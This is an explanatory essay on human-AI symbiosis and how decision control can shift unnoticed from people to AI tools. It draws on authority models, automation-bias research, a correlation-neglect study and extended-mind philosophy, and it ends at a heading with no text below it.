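# Human-AI symbiosis and unnoticed shifts in who makes decisions

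## What human-AI symbiosis is and what an unnoticed shift would mean

Human-AI symbiosis is a working arrangement in which a person and an AI system contribute so closely to the same thinking or decision that their contributions are hard to separate. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan on which software has already marked the suspicious areas, and a manager talking a plan through with a chatbot before sending it out. The person usually has the final say formally, since the radiologist signs the report and the manager's name is on the plan. It is less clear how much of the outcome that person still decides, and whether anyone would notice if that share shrank.

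### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's clerk

The idea is much older than the systems that now make it common. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the word from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree, and neither species can survive without the other. He wanted to couple people and computers about as tightly, for two purposes. Computers then mostly ran procedures fixed in advance, and he hoped they could also help earlier, while a person was still working out what the problem was. He also wanted computers to produce answers in time for people to use them. He pointed out that a commander who had to wait until next week for a computer's output would get it after the battle was over.

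Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He based this partly on a log of his own working hours in 1957, in which about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. In one case, several hours of calculation led to a few seconds of understanding. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but the proposal to give computers the preparatory work follows naturally from it.

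Two remarks in the same paper make the division less clear. Licklider expected the contributions of person and computer to "blend together so completely" in many operations that they would be hard to separate. In his example of a decision, both find relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests a course of action that matches the person's intuition. He did not ask which of them had decided. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought of symbiosis as an interim, lasting perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500, before machines outdid the brain at most things. He refused to call it symbiosis when engineers had tried to automate everything and the remaining operators, who were there "more to help than to be helped", did whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

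In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He proposed to improve the whole system of a trained human being together with tools, language and methods, and did not have a partner for that person in mind. He pictured an architect at a large screen, assisted by a computer he called the "clerk". The architect cuts into a hillside, sets the thickness of the walls and moves the building five feet, while the clerk draws, looks things up and calculates. When the architect checks whether glare from the windows could blind a driver, the clerk works out that one window will reflect onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect raised the question and also decides what to do about the window.

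*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of this literature, traces to these two texts a lasting split between treating the computer as a colleague (Licklider) and as a tool (Engelbart). The contrast is useful but a little too neat, because Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, whereas Licklider gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising patterns. Tong also finds that later writers often use "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake a promise about the computer as a tool for one about the computer as a colleague.

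### The promise in "augmented intelligence"

Advocates of human-AI symbiosis promise that the person stays in charge. At Davos in January 2017, Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM, said her company avoided the term AI "because we are augmenting intelligence". TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* reported that she also foresaw "a symbiotic relationship" and said the human "needs to remain in control of the system". IBM posted the principles she presented there as *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*, which states that such systems "will and should remain within human control". That phrase combines a forecast with a demand, and evidence could refute only the forecast.

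Medicine adopted the same vocabulary. When the American Medical Association (AMA) passed its first AI policy in 2018, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". The AMA's current definition, in *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, emphasises AI's assistive role and a design that enhances human intelligence instead of replacing it. More than 80 per cent of physicians now report using AI in their work, double the 2023 rate.

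Augmented intelligence is the use of AI to strengthen human judgement, with the person meant to remain the decision maker. This definition describes what a product is for, which may differ from how people use it. A hospital could buy a tool that fits the definition and find two years later that its doctors approve whatever the tool proposes, without any single step having looked like a change of policy. BBC Science Focus' *Augmented Intelligence* gives an everyday example of this progression. If a word processor can check the spelling, why not let it reword the sentence, and then why not let it write the whole piece?

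### Signing a decision and settling it

Two terms help to describe what might change in that hospital. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. Effective control is the degree to which a party's own judgement determines the decision. (Economists have a related notion, "real authority", with a mathematical model behind it.)

At a hypothetical bank, software reads each loan application and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer must sign before any loan goes out. Over a year she signs 2,000 decisions and departs from the recommendation in six of them, so her override rate, the share of recommendations that she changes or rejects, is 0.3 per cent. She has full formal authority, and the low override rate alone does not show that her effective control is close to nil.

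Suppose she reads every file and decides before looking at the screen. If she and the software are both good, they will agree nearly all the time, and the bank would have made almost the same loans without the software. Now suppose she only glances at the recommendation and signs. The override rate could be identical. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what she would have done had the recommendation been different. If the software wrongly marked a sound application for refusal, she would approve it if she had read the file, but turn it down if she had only glanced at the screen. Effective control depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it comes in degrees, because a decision can depend partly on her judgement and partly on the software's output.

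When the officer stops exercising judgement, some of her control passes to other people rather than to a machine. Somebody in the bank's risk department chose the cut-off score and a vendor chose the data, and these people may never see an application.

A real dispute of this kind reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it merely passed on information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. The German court that referred the case doubted this, because in its view the score normally determines whether and how the lender will contract with the person. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly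 on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the central finding, that a poor score leads "in almost all cases" to refusal.

That finding is weaker evidence about control than it sounds. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. A lender who refuses nearly everyone with a poor score might also have refused most of the same people after reading their files. The judges decided how the law should treat heavy dependence on a score, but they did not measure that dependence.

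British law now draws a similar line. The data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A person's signature may therefore not be enough, and in some workplaces it evidently isn't. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator looked at how more than 30 employers use automated hiring tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

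### Control can move before the choice

So far the loan officer has faced a finished recommendation, but a decision also includes the steps that come before it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the loan office, gathering means pulling the applicant's bank records and credit history, and analysis turns them into a risk score. Someone or something then chooses whether to approve the loan. Acting on that choice means sending the applicant a letter and, if the loan is approved, transferring the money.

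If the bank, worried about rubber-stamping, removes the recommendation from the screen, the officer does all the choosing herself, using a score and a short summary. Two applicants might have the same score of 540 and the same note about missed payments. One missed them during a long stay in hospital, is now back at work, and enclosed a letter explaining this. The other spends more than he earns every month. The software gathers only structured records, so the letter never reached the summary, and the officer has no ground for deciding differently about the two applicants. Nobody pressed her or told her what to do, but the difference she would have cared about most was lost two stages earlier.

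The SCHUFA case has this feature too. The company disclosed its methods only in broad terms and kept the elements of the score and their weighting secret. The referring court observed that a lender could not explain these details to the applicant because the lender did not have them. The lender is free to ignore the score but cannot redo the analysis.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often cause this by accident, when they mean to support a decision but end up automating the analysis within it. Usually the system produces a recommendation with an explanation, and the person reasons backwards from that output, which risks turning a decision maker into a passive supervisor. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't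 show how common it is.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose framework Tong describes at length, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. A digital camera automates much of the work of adjusting for light and stabilising the image, but the photographer still controls the picture. That seems right, so automating the gathering or analysis of information is not in itself a loss of control. A person's control depends largely on whether she can inspect what the automated step did, and on whether that step discarded anything she would have wanted.

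People did not have full control before AI either. Licklider noticed that his choice of what to work on depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on what was clerically feasible. A loan officer in 1960 saw what a filing clerk had put in the folder. The fair comparison is between the AI system and the arrangement it replaced, which also left things out.

### Relying too much and too little

Effective control concerns whose judgement determines a decision. Separate terms, most of them from research on cockpits and control rooms, describe whether people rely on a machine wisely. Parasuraman and Riley set out many of these terms in 1997 in *Humans and Automation*, where "misuse" means relying on automation too much and "disuse" means neglecting it. Over-reliance and under-reliance are the more common terms today.

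Over-reliance is following an AI system when one's own judgement or a check would have given a better result. The loan officer thinks an applicant's stated income looks too high but approves the loan because the software recommends it, though one phone call to the employer would have exposed the lie. Under-reliance is ignoring or discounting the system when following it would have given a better result. She turns down a nervous young man because she dislikes his manner, even though the software scores him well and its scores have predicted repayment better than she has for years. Under-reliance is harder to detect here, since nobody finds out that the man would have repaid.

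Parasuraman and Riley trace biased decisions and failures of monitoring to over-reliance on automation. These problems are now called automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to act on an automated cue, or to miss a problem because no cue appeared, instead of weighing other evidence. For example, the officer has two payslips with different employers' names on them, but she doesn't look at them again because the fraud warning hasn't lit up. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. After the software has matched addresses correctly for two years, the officer quietly drops the weekly spot check. Automation bias shows up in how someone handles a particular case, while complacency can set in during a month when nothing goes wrong.

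Each of these words means something different from lost control. If the software judges better than the officer and no practicable check would improve on it, she can follow it every time without over-relying, while having almost no effective control. She can also use her own judgement to settle nearly everything in a year and still over-rely badly on one afternoon. Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined by results, so a researcher needs to know the right answer to identify them, but effective control can be measured even where no right answer exists, as with a question of taste or policy.

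### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about an unnoticed shift combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: effective control moved, the people involved did not notice, and they would not have agreed to it.

Showing that control moved to an AI system requires evidence from two points in time, or at least a clear record of how the parties meant to divide the work. At each point, it also requires some evidence of what the person would have decided without the advice. Showing that the system has a great deal of influence today is not enough, because the loan officer who departs from six recommendations in 2,000 may have departed from just as few under the paper scorecard her bank used before. Errors are a poor substitute for this evidence. People also follow bad advice from human colleagues, and an officer who over-relies on the software in her fifth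 year may have done so since she started.

Finding out whether anyone noticed a shift means comparing what people think is happening with what is actually happening. The evidence must show both that control moved and that people were unaware of it. An experiment might show that people cannot tell that a suggestion swayed their answer to one question, but this would not show that control had moved, since the same people might overrule the next ten suggestions. Control can also move openly, as when a bank instructs its staff to accept the score on every loan below a certain sum. "Those involved" may know different things. The loan officer may know that she is signing whatever the screen shows, while her manager sees a stack of signed forms and assumes that somebody read the files.

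Agreement is the hardest of the three to establish because it is hypothetical. The officer might be surprised to learn that her judgement has determined almost nothing for a year, yet not object. She might even be relieved, especially if fewer borrowers are defaulting and she gets home earlier. Handing a task to a better judge is often sensible. But she might equally object, even if the decisions had improved, because she had been answering to applicants for judgements she thought were hers. The quality of the results therefore doesn't establish whether she would consent, since people also knowingly accept arrangements that sometimes fail. It also matters whose agreement is in question, because a bank may welcome an arrangement that its officer only tolerates and its applicants would reject.

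A person can also notice a shift in control without consenting to it. An officer with ninety files to clear by five o'clock may know exactly how little she decides and resent it. She never agreed to the shift, but she noticed it from the start, so telling her how much the software influences her would change nothing about her day.

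## Formal models of how control moves without being handed over

A loan officer who works with AI may keep the right to decide but make very few of the decisions herself. Economists described the same situation among managers and their subordinates long before it arose with AI. A formal model can show how this happens when everyone involved behaves sensibly, but it can't establish how common it is.

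### Who decides when the boss has not looked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, or effective control. In its model, an agent recommends a project and a principal can always overrule the recommendation. There are several projects, which look alike at first. One is best for the principal, one is best for the agent, and at least one is so bad that neither would want to choose without knowing which is which. Each can put effort into finding out, and learns either everything or nothing.

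If the principal learns the options' payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it is at least tolerable for her, while overruling him would mean picking at random from options that include a disastrous one. He therefore has real authority whenever he knows the payoffs and she doesn't, although she could overrule him at any time.

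How hard a manager looks for the best project herself depends on how good her subordinate is. Suppose the best project is worth £100 to her. A mediocre subordinate finds the answer half the time, and his recommendations give her 60 per cent of the best value on average. If she never looks, she can expect £30, so knowing the answer herself would be worth another £70. An excellent and loyal subordinate finds the answer 95 per cent of the time and gives her 95 per cent of the value. Knowing the answer herself would then add less than £10, so she will spend her time on something else, and the subordinate gains real authority because his advice is better.

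Overload and urgency also shift control to the subordinate. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide before a product goes out of date will investigate only briefly. If her interests and the subordinate's are close enough, she approves his proposal without investigating. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a busy principal gets more initiative from him. This benefit does not extend to software, which computes the same score however often its user rejects it.

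One proposed measure of real authority is how often a superior overrules her agents, corrected for proposals that agents never make because they expect a refusal. Similarly, if a bank's engineers retune its software each year to match what its officers approve, the officers will override it less often because they have influenced it.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the agent in the model has his own interests. Loan software need not have any, but somebody chose its cut-off score and decided what it displays. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the 1997 distinction to this case and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval.

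### A better machine and a less attentive person

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to this model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation must choose whether a person or an AI makes the final decision. The AI finds the organisation's best project with a fixed probability, without effort. The person's chance of success depends on her effort, and when she succeeds she tends to favour the project she prefers.

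The person's effort falls as the AI improves, whoever makes the final decision, because her findings matter only when the AI fails if the AI decides, and she can fall back on its suggestion if she decides. For example, with the simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use for illustration, if an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time makes the final decision, she puts in enough effort to succeed 20 per cent of the time. If she makes the decision instead, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to her as her own, she puts in enough effort to succeed 60 per cent of the time. With an AI that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, that figure would be 80 per cent.

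Formal authority therefore slows the decline in an employee's effort but does not stop it. If she likes the AI's choices as much as her own, formal authority makes no difference, and she puts in the same low effort with or without it. This complicates the promise of augmented intelligence, because formal authority does least to maintain the effort of conscientious employees who share the organisation's aims.

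A better AI can leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the person's preferred option gives the organisation 80 per cent of the best value. With no AI, she puts in full effort and the organisation gets 80. Now it installs an AI that succeeds half the time and lets it make the final decision. The AI contributes 50. In the other half of cases, the person now succeeds only half the time and adds 20, so the organisation gets 70. It gains only if the AI succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do best to keep its staff alert by choosing a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose choices they dislike.

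Everyone in this model knows exactly how good the AI is, so the person deliberately reduces her effort by the amount that best serves her own goals. Real people have to guess how good the AI is, so they may not reduce their effort by the right amount. An experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, gives some support for the direction of the effect. In it, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé.

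### A reviewer who sensibly stops checking

In an invented example, checking one file costs £1 of the loan officer's time and catches 80 per cent of the software's errors, and each error that gets through costs £40. A check therefore saves, on average, £32 (80 per cent of £40) multiplied by the chance that the file contains an error. This saving exceeds the £1 cost only if the error rate is above 1 in 32, or 3.125 per cent.

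| Software's error rate | Cost per case if she checks | Cost per case if she doesn't | What she does | Errors that get through in 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at first | £1.40 | £2.00 | Checks | 20 |
| 2% after an update | £1.16 | £0.80 | Stops | 40 |
| 5% again | £1.40 | £2.00 | Still does not check | 100 |

After the update, she is right to stop checking, because the average cost of a case drops from £1.40 to £0.80. Twice as many errors now get through, although the software makes fewer than half as many as before. At these prices, the £2,000 she saves on checking still outweighs the cost of the extra errors.

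Then the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer and the error rate goes back to 5 per cent. Each case now costs £2.00, 60p more than if she were checking, or £1,200 more over the year. She sees no sign of this, because she learned the error rate from her checks and no longer makes any. The losses will eventually appear as defaults, but perhaps two years later and in another department's accounts.

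Control can therefore move completely, for a good reason, and the change can later be invisible. She corrected about 4 per cent of cases while she was checking, and now she corrects none. She noticed that she had stopped checking and agreed to it, but she missed that the reason for stopping had gone. Her manager, who sees 2,000 signatures a year whether or not she checks, may have missed both that she stopped and that the reason had gone.

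She is rational only in a narrow sense, because she treats the error rate as fixed. A reviewer who expected it to change might keep checking 100 files a year. At a 2 per cent error rate each check loses 36p on average, so this would cost £36 a year, a small sum to guard against a loss of £1,200. The warning would be faint, however, because if the error rate rose to 5 per cent she would find about four errors in her 100 files instead of one or two.

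*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general version of this choice, in which an unbiased worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the output. She can still do worse work for her employer than before the AI arrived, because the two of them weigh failure differently. If an error costs the bank £40 but causes the officer only £20 worth of trouble, checking is worthwhile for her only above a 6.25 per cent error rate, so she would never have checked in the first place. Workers who are good at verifying become more valuable with AI, while those who are bad at it may rationally delegate too much.

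The model also suggests that such a shift need not be gradual. The worker's gain from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates, so she does best to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny improvement in the AI or difference in her skill at verifying its work can switch her from one to the other. Someone who looks only for a slow decline could therefore miss a change that happens within a week.

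The example's fixed catch rate of 80 per cent is generous. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are expensive, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. If the officer's catch rate fell to 50 per cent, checking would be worthwhile only above a 5 per cent error rate, and she would gain nothing by resuming checks when the errors came back. A bank that has never measured its officers' catch rate does not know the error rate above which checking is worthwhile.

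The bank could pay her to keep looking, but Bastani and Cachon, whose research Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises, find that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. In this example, a bonus for each error she catches has to cover more checks as errors become rarer. It has to be £25 at a 5 per cent error rate, £62.50 at 2 per cent and £250 at half a per cent.

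### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the reviewer has lost control by not looking, and she knows she isn't looking. She can also lose control when she looks carefully, weighs the AI's view against her own and believes she has confirmed it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects the key test results, so she counts them again as if they were new evidence.

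Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when both rest on the same evidence. Experiments had found it among people combining several sources long before chatbots, and Amin and colleagues cite further evidence from financial decisions. With correlation neglect, extra information can make decisions worse on average, which can't happen with perfect reasoning because one can always ignore the information.

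In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the same team of Kong, Lyu and colleagues works out when this happens. They measure evidence by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Using logarithms means that independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose missed payments are three times as common among applicants who will default as among those who won't, and that default and repayment were equally likely initially. An applicant with missed payments then has a 75 per cent probability of default. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the odds to nine to one, or a probability of 90 per cent. If the officer has seen the missed payments and the software warns her because of the same missed payments, the correct probability is still 75 per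 cent, but it will seem to her like 90 per cent.

In the model, a worker adds up her own evidence and the AI's, each multiplied by a weight, and answers yes if the total is positive. Five quantities determine how well she does:

- H and A, the capabilities of the human and the AI, meaning how informative each one's evidence is.
- L, the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has.
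- c, her awareness of the overlap, from 0 (she treats the AI's evidence as wholly new) to 1 (she sees the overlap correctly).
- t, her trust, where 1 means she takes the AI's evidence at face value and a lower number means she discounts it.

The weights she uses are:

u (on her own evidence) = (H − AcL) / (H − Ac²L²)

v (on the AI's evidence) = t × H(1 − cL) / (H − Ac²L²)

Her accuracy is then Φ[(uH + vA) / √(2(u²H + v²A + 2uvAL))], where Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability. Either party alone has an accuracy of Φ(√(capability/2)).

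In one example, a worker has capability 1, an AI has capability 0.5, and 90 per cent of the AI's evidence is already hers. Alone, she is right 76.0 per cent of the time and the AI 69.1 per cent. She trusts the AI fully (t = 1) and is unaware of the overlap (c = 0), so both weights are 1. The top of the fraction is 1.5 and the bottom is √4.8, or 2.19, which gives her an accuracy of 75.3 per cent with the AI. With no overlap, the same AI would have raised her accuracy to 80.7 per cent. The ideal weights, which give the AI's evidence less than a fifth of the weight of her own, would result in 76.1 per cent.

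An employer would struggle to detect a loss of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy, but the same model implies that the AI changes the worker's answer in about 90 cases out of 1,000. Roughly 48 of those answers go from right to wrong and 41 from wrong to right, so her accuracy barely changes. In each case, she thinks she has weighed the evidence.

Kong and colleagues divide situations into regions by whether the human, the AI or the two together would be most accurate. With full trust, no awareness and 90 per cent overlap, the worker does best alone if the AI's capability is below 0.8. The pair does best between 0.8 and about 1.07, and above that the AI does best alone. The pair therefore does best only when the AI is right between 73.6 and 76.8 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent overlap, the pair does best with any AI that is right no more than 81.6 per cent of the time. A worker with the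 ideal weights would never do worse than either party alone, so in this model the harm comes entirely from how she combines the evidence. This may help explain why a meta-analysis found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Distrusting the AI can help. If the worker in the example weighted the AI's evidence at only a quarter of its face value and still failed to notice the overlap, she would be right 76.1 per cent of the time, which matches the ideal to one decimal place. Giving the evidence too little weight would nearly cancel out her failure to notice the overlap. Training her to trust the AI more, without also teaching her about the overlap, would therefore make her decisions worse.

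### What workers did with GPT-4o

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment in which 650 people recruited through Prolific answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from a chatbot. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was either OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was strong at the time, or Meta's smaller and weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants had to answer each question alone before they could consult the chatbot. Their solo answers record what they would have decided without the AI, which is the evidence needed to measure effective control.

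Kong and colleagues used 2,199 of these paired answers, from 315 people. Accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent when people answered alone to 82.4 per cent with the AI, but they gave the AI's evidence only 28.5 per cent of the ideal weight. People working with GPT-4o were right 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o in 70 per cent of cases. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be correct followed it in about 92 per cent of those cases and raised accuracy to 87.7 per cent.

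These workers gave GPT-4o's evidence only 28.5 per cent of the proper weight, yet they still sided with it in most disagreements because its evidence was usually much stronger than theirs. On a question that GPT-4o always gets right, Kong and colleagues put the strength of its evidence at 5.3, which falls to 1.5 at that weight. The evidence of a person who said she was very confident was worth 1.3. People can therefore rely on an AI too little, by this measure, and still lose much of their effective control.

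The "ideal weight" needs some caution because Kong and colleagues calculated the AI's evidence from its accuracy over about 50 attempts at each question. A participant saw only one conversation and could not know that record, so some of the apparent distrust may have been reasonable. The results with Llama-3.1-8b are another reason for caution, since the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse there than the real people. Those people could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake, while the rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question.

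The experiment also provides little evidence about the harm from double counting. At the level of trust these people showed, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86 per cent. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap were 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama-3.1-8b, and an alternative method gave 48 and 37 per cent. They could rule out that people were completely unaware of the overlap, but one method put awareness at about 0.3 and the other at 1. The prediction that a weak and redundant AI makes people perform worse still needs to be tested where overlap is high, such as when a loan officer and her software read the same credit file.

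Both chatbots date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. In the formal model, a much more capable AI is further into the region where it does better alone, so distrusting it should do more harm. People may also trust today's systems more than these participants trusted theirs, but this data can't show whether they do.

Several other simplifications matter for questions of control. The model allows two possible answers, while the questions had four. It treats each decision separately, so it cannot represent trust building up over months of good results. It ranks arrangements by accuracy alone, so the label "automation" on a region doesn't show that anybody would agree to hand the decision over.

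It also assumes that the worker's own evidence stays fixed, which the earlier models give good reason to doubt. An officer who trusts the software may stop opening the files and read only its summary, so that everything she knows about an applicant comes from the software. By Kong and colleagues' own results, a person with no evidence beyond the AI's can at best match its accuracy, however carefully she weighs that evidence.

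## Philosophical arguments about when shared thinking is a loss of control

The formal models treat the loan officer and her software as two parties who each contribute to a decision. Some philosophers argue instead that a person and a tool form a single thinking system if they work together closely enough. Moving work from the person to the tool would then be no more a loss of control than moving it from one part of the brain to another.

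### Otto's notebook

The argument dates from 1998, when Clark and Chalmers asked in *The Extended Mind* where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000, so players often turn a shape just to see whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

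Their best-known example extends this claim to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that part of his belief was in the notebook.

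They did not think that everything a person can look up belongs to her mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary. They expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people, but thought that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might meet them for the other.

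### From a notebook to a chatbot

A chatbot on a phone can meet the first two conditions about as well as a notebook. The other two are harder to meet. Otto has already judged what is in his notebook because he wrote it, but a chatbot's answer to a new question may contain a judgement that its user has never made. If she accepts the answer automatically, she risks over-relying on the chatbot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a language model used well fails the 1998 conditions because it is "consulted, not extended". A user who never checks the answers comes closest to having a chatbot as part of her mind, but her control is also the most in doubt.

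Clark himself has since applied the idea to generative AI. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe "Digital Andy", an OpenAI model that they connected to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Smart and colleagues concluded that the database does not extend the model as the notebook extends Otto. A major reason was that Otto chooses when to open his notebook, while Digital Andy depends on another program to supply the passages. Human users can differ in a similar way. A loan officer who consults the software when a file puzzles her is like Otto, but one whose screen shows a score before she opens the file is more like Digital Andy.

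They also imagine an Inga who remembers the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. In their view, remembering the address doesn't stop the notebook from being part of her thinking, provided she acts on what it says. By the same reasoning, an officer who could assess a loan herself but goes by the score is not using the judgement she still has.

Others go further. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) want designers to model AI as part of its user's self. The psychologists Shaw and Nave count AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. On this view, a shift towards the AI need not be a loss. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that people have always reorganised their thinking around outside aids such as writing, and they see the danger in unstructured delegation, not in the loss of skills as such. But they leave goals, value judgements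 and oversight to the human, so their proposal still needs a person who can disagree with the AI.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of imagined users to argue that a thinking system is not automatically an agent. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often upsets them without noticing. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take their feelings into account. Reko, who has a busy job and children to drive around, installs an assistant that plans his day, drafts his messages and advises him which tasks to drop. After a while he no longer feels in charge. Riku and Reko may depend on their devices equally closely, but Telakivi and colleagues would count the helmet as part of an enlarged agent and the assistant as something that suppresses an agent. They have to decide whether Reko has lost control before they can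 say whether the assistant is part of him, so the extended mind argument cannot settle the question of control for them.

If an AI is treated as part of a person, that person also becomes responsible for its faults. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate. The blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is only a tool, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the prejudiced decisions are hers, even though she couldn't see the prejudice. They support this second reading with the example of Anna, an architect who deserves much of the credit for designs she makes with software because she controls and coordinates the process. Like Engelbart's architect with his clerk, Anna still makes many of the decisions when the computer does much of the work.

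### Opaque, changeable and owned by someone else

Nobody can read a neural network the way Otto can read every page of his notebook. According to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), part of the problem is that AI systems rarely show their users when they are failing. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding his breath during a scan. But an AI system may present a wrong answer exactly as it presents a right one, so its user can't tell when to stop and think.

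A defender of the extended mind can reply that brains are opaque too. Inga doesn't know how she retrieves the address, and she doesn't need to. That is a good answer to anyone who demands that people understand every mechanism they think with, but it doesn't address the missing warnings. When Inga only half remembers an address, she may feel unsure and ask a passer-by. Buijsman and colleagues call this monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition, and they worry that a smooth exchange with an AI can leave someone feeling certain when she shouldn't be. They also think better design could supply some of the warnings, which makes opacity an objection to particular systems and not to every close partnership with AI.

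A company can also change a chatbot overnight, while Otto's notebook normally changes only when he writes in it. Clark and Chalmers considered the related worry that someone might take the notebook away. They replied that a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain, and that this possibility doesn't stop her from having beliefs. But companies routinely change commercial AI systems, and Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe what someone else had slipped into his notebook.

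They could have given a better reply by using their own suggestion that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Anyone who accepts the extended mind therefore has more reason to object when a company secretly alters a system that people think with. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues similarly that even if an AI only supports a user's reasoning and isn't part of the user's mind, a company that systematically disrupts that support owes a justification in proportion to what the user loses.

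In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett use "scaffolding" for anything outside a person that changes the mental demands of a task. They call it hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone else. A confusing calendar that wastes its user's time is bad scaffolding but not hostile, because nobody gains from it. Their main example of hostile scaffolding is the modern gambling machine, together with the systems casinos use to manage it.

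The philosopher Kim Sterelny had doubted that such exploitation would be a serious problem, partly because people share many of the resources they think with, which helps keep those resources reliable. Wikipedia's many readers, for example, can find and correct its mistakes. A private conversation with a chatbot lacks that protection, because no other reader sees the advice. Still, a company can profit from a system without the system harming its users. A bank's cut-off score serves the bank, but it may also keep borrowers out of debts they could not repay. To establish exploitation, a critic has to show that the system harms the user's own interests.

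### Would she endorse how the decision came about?

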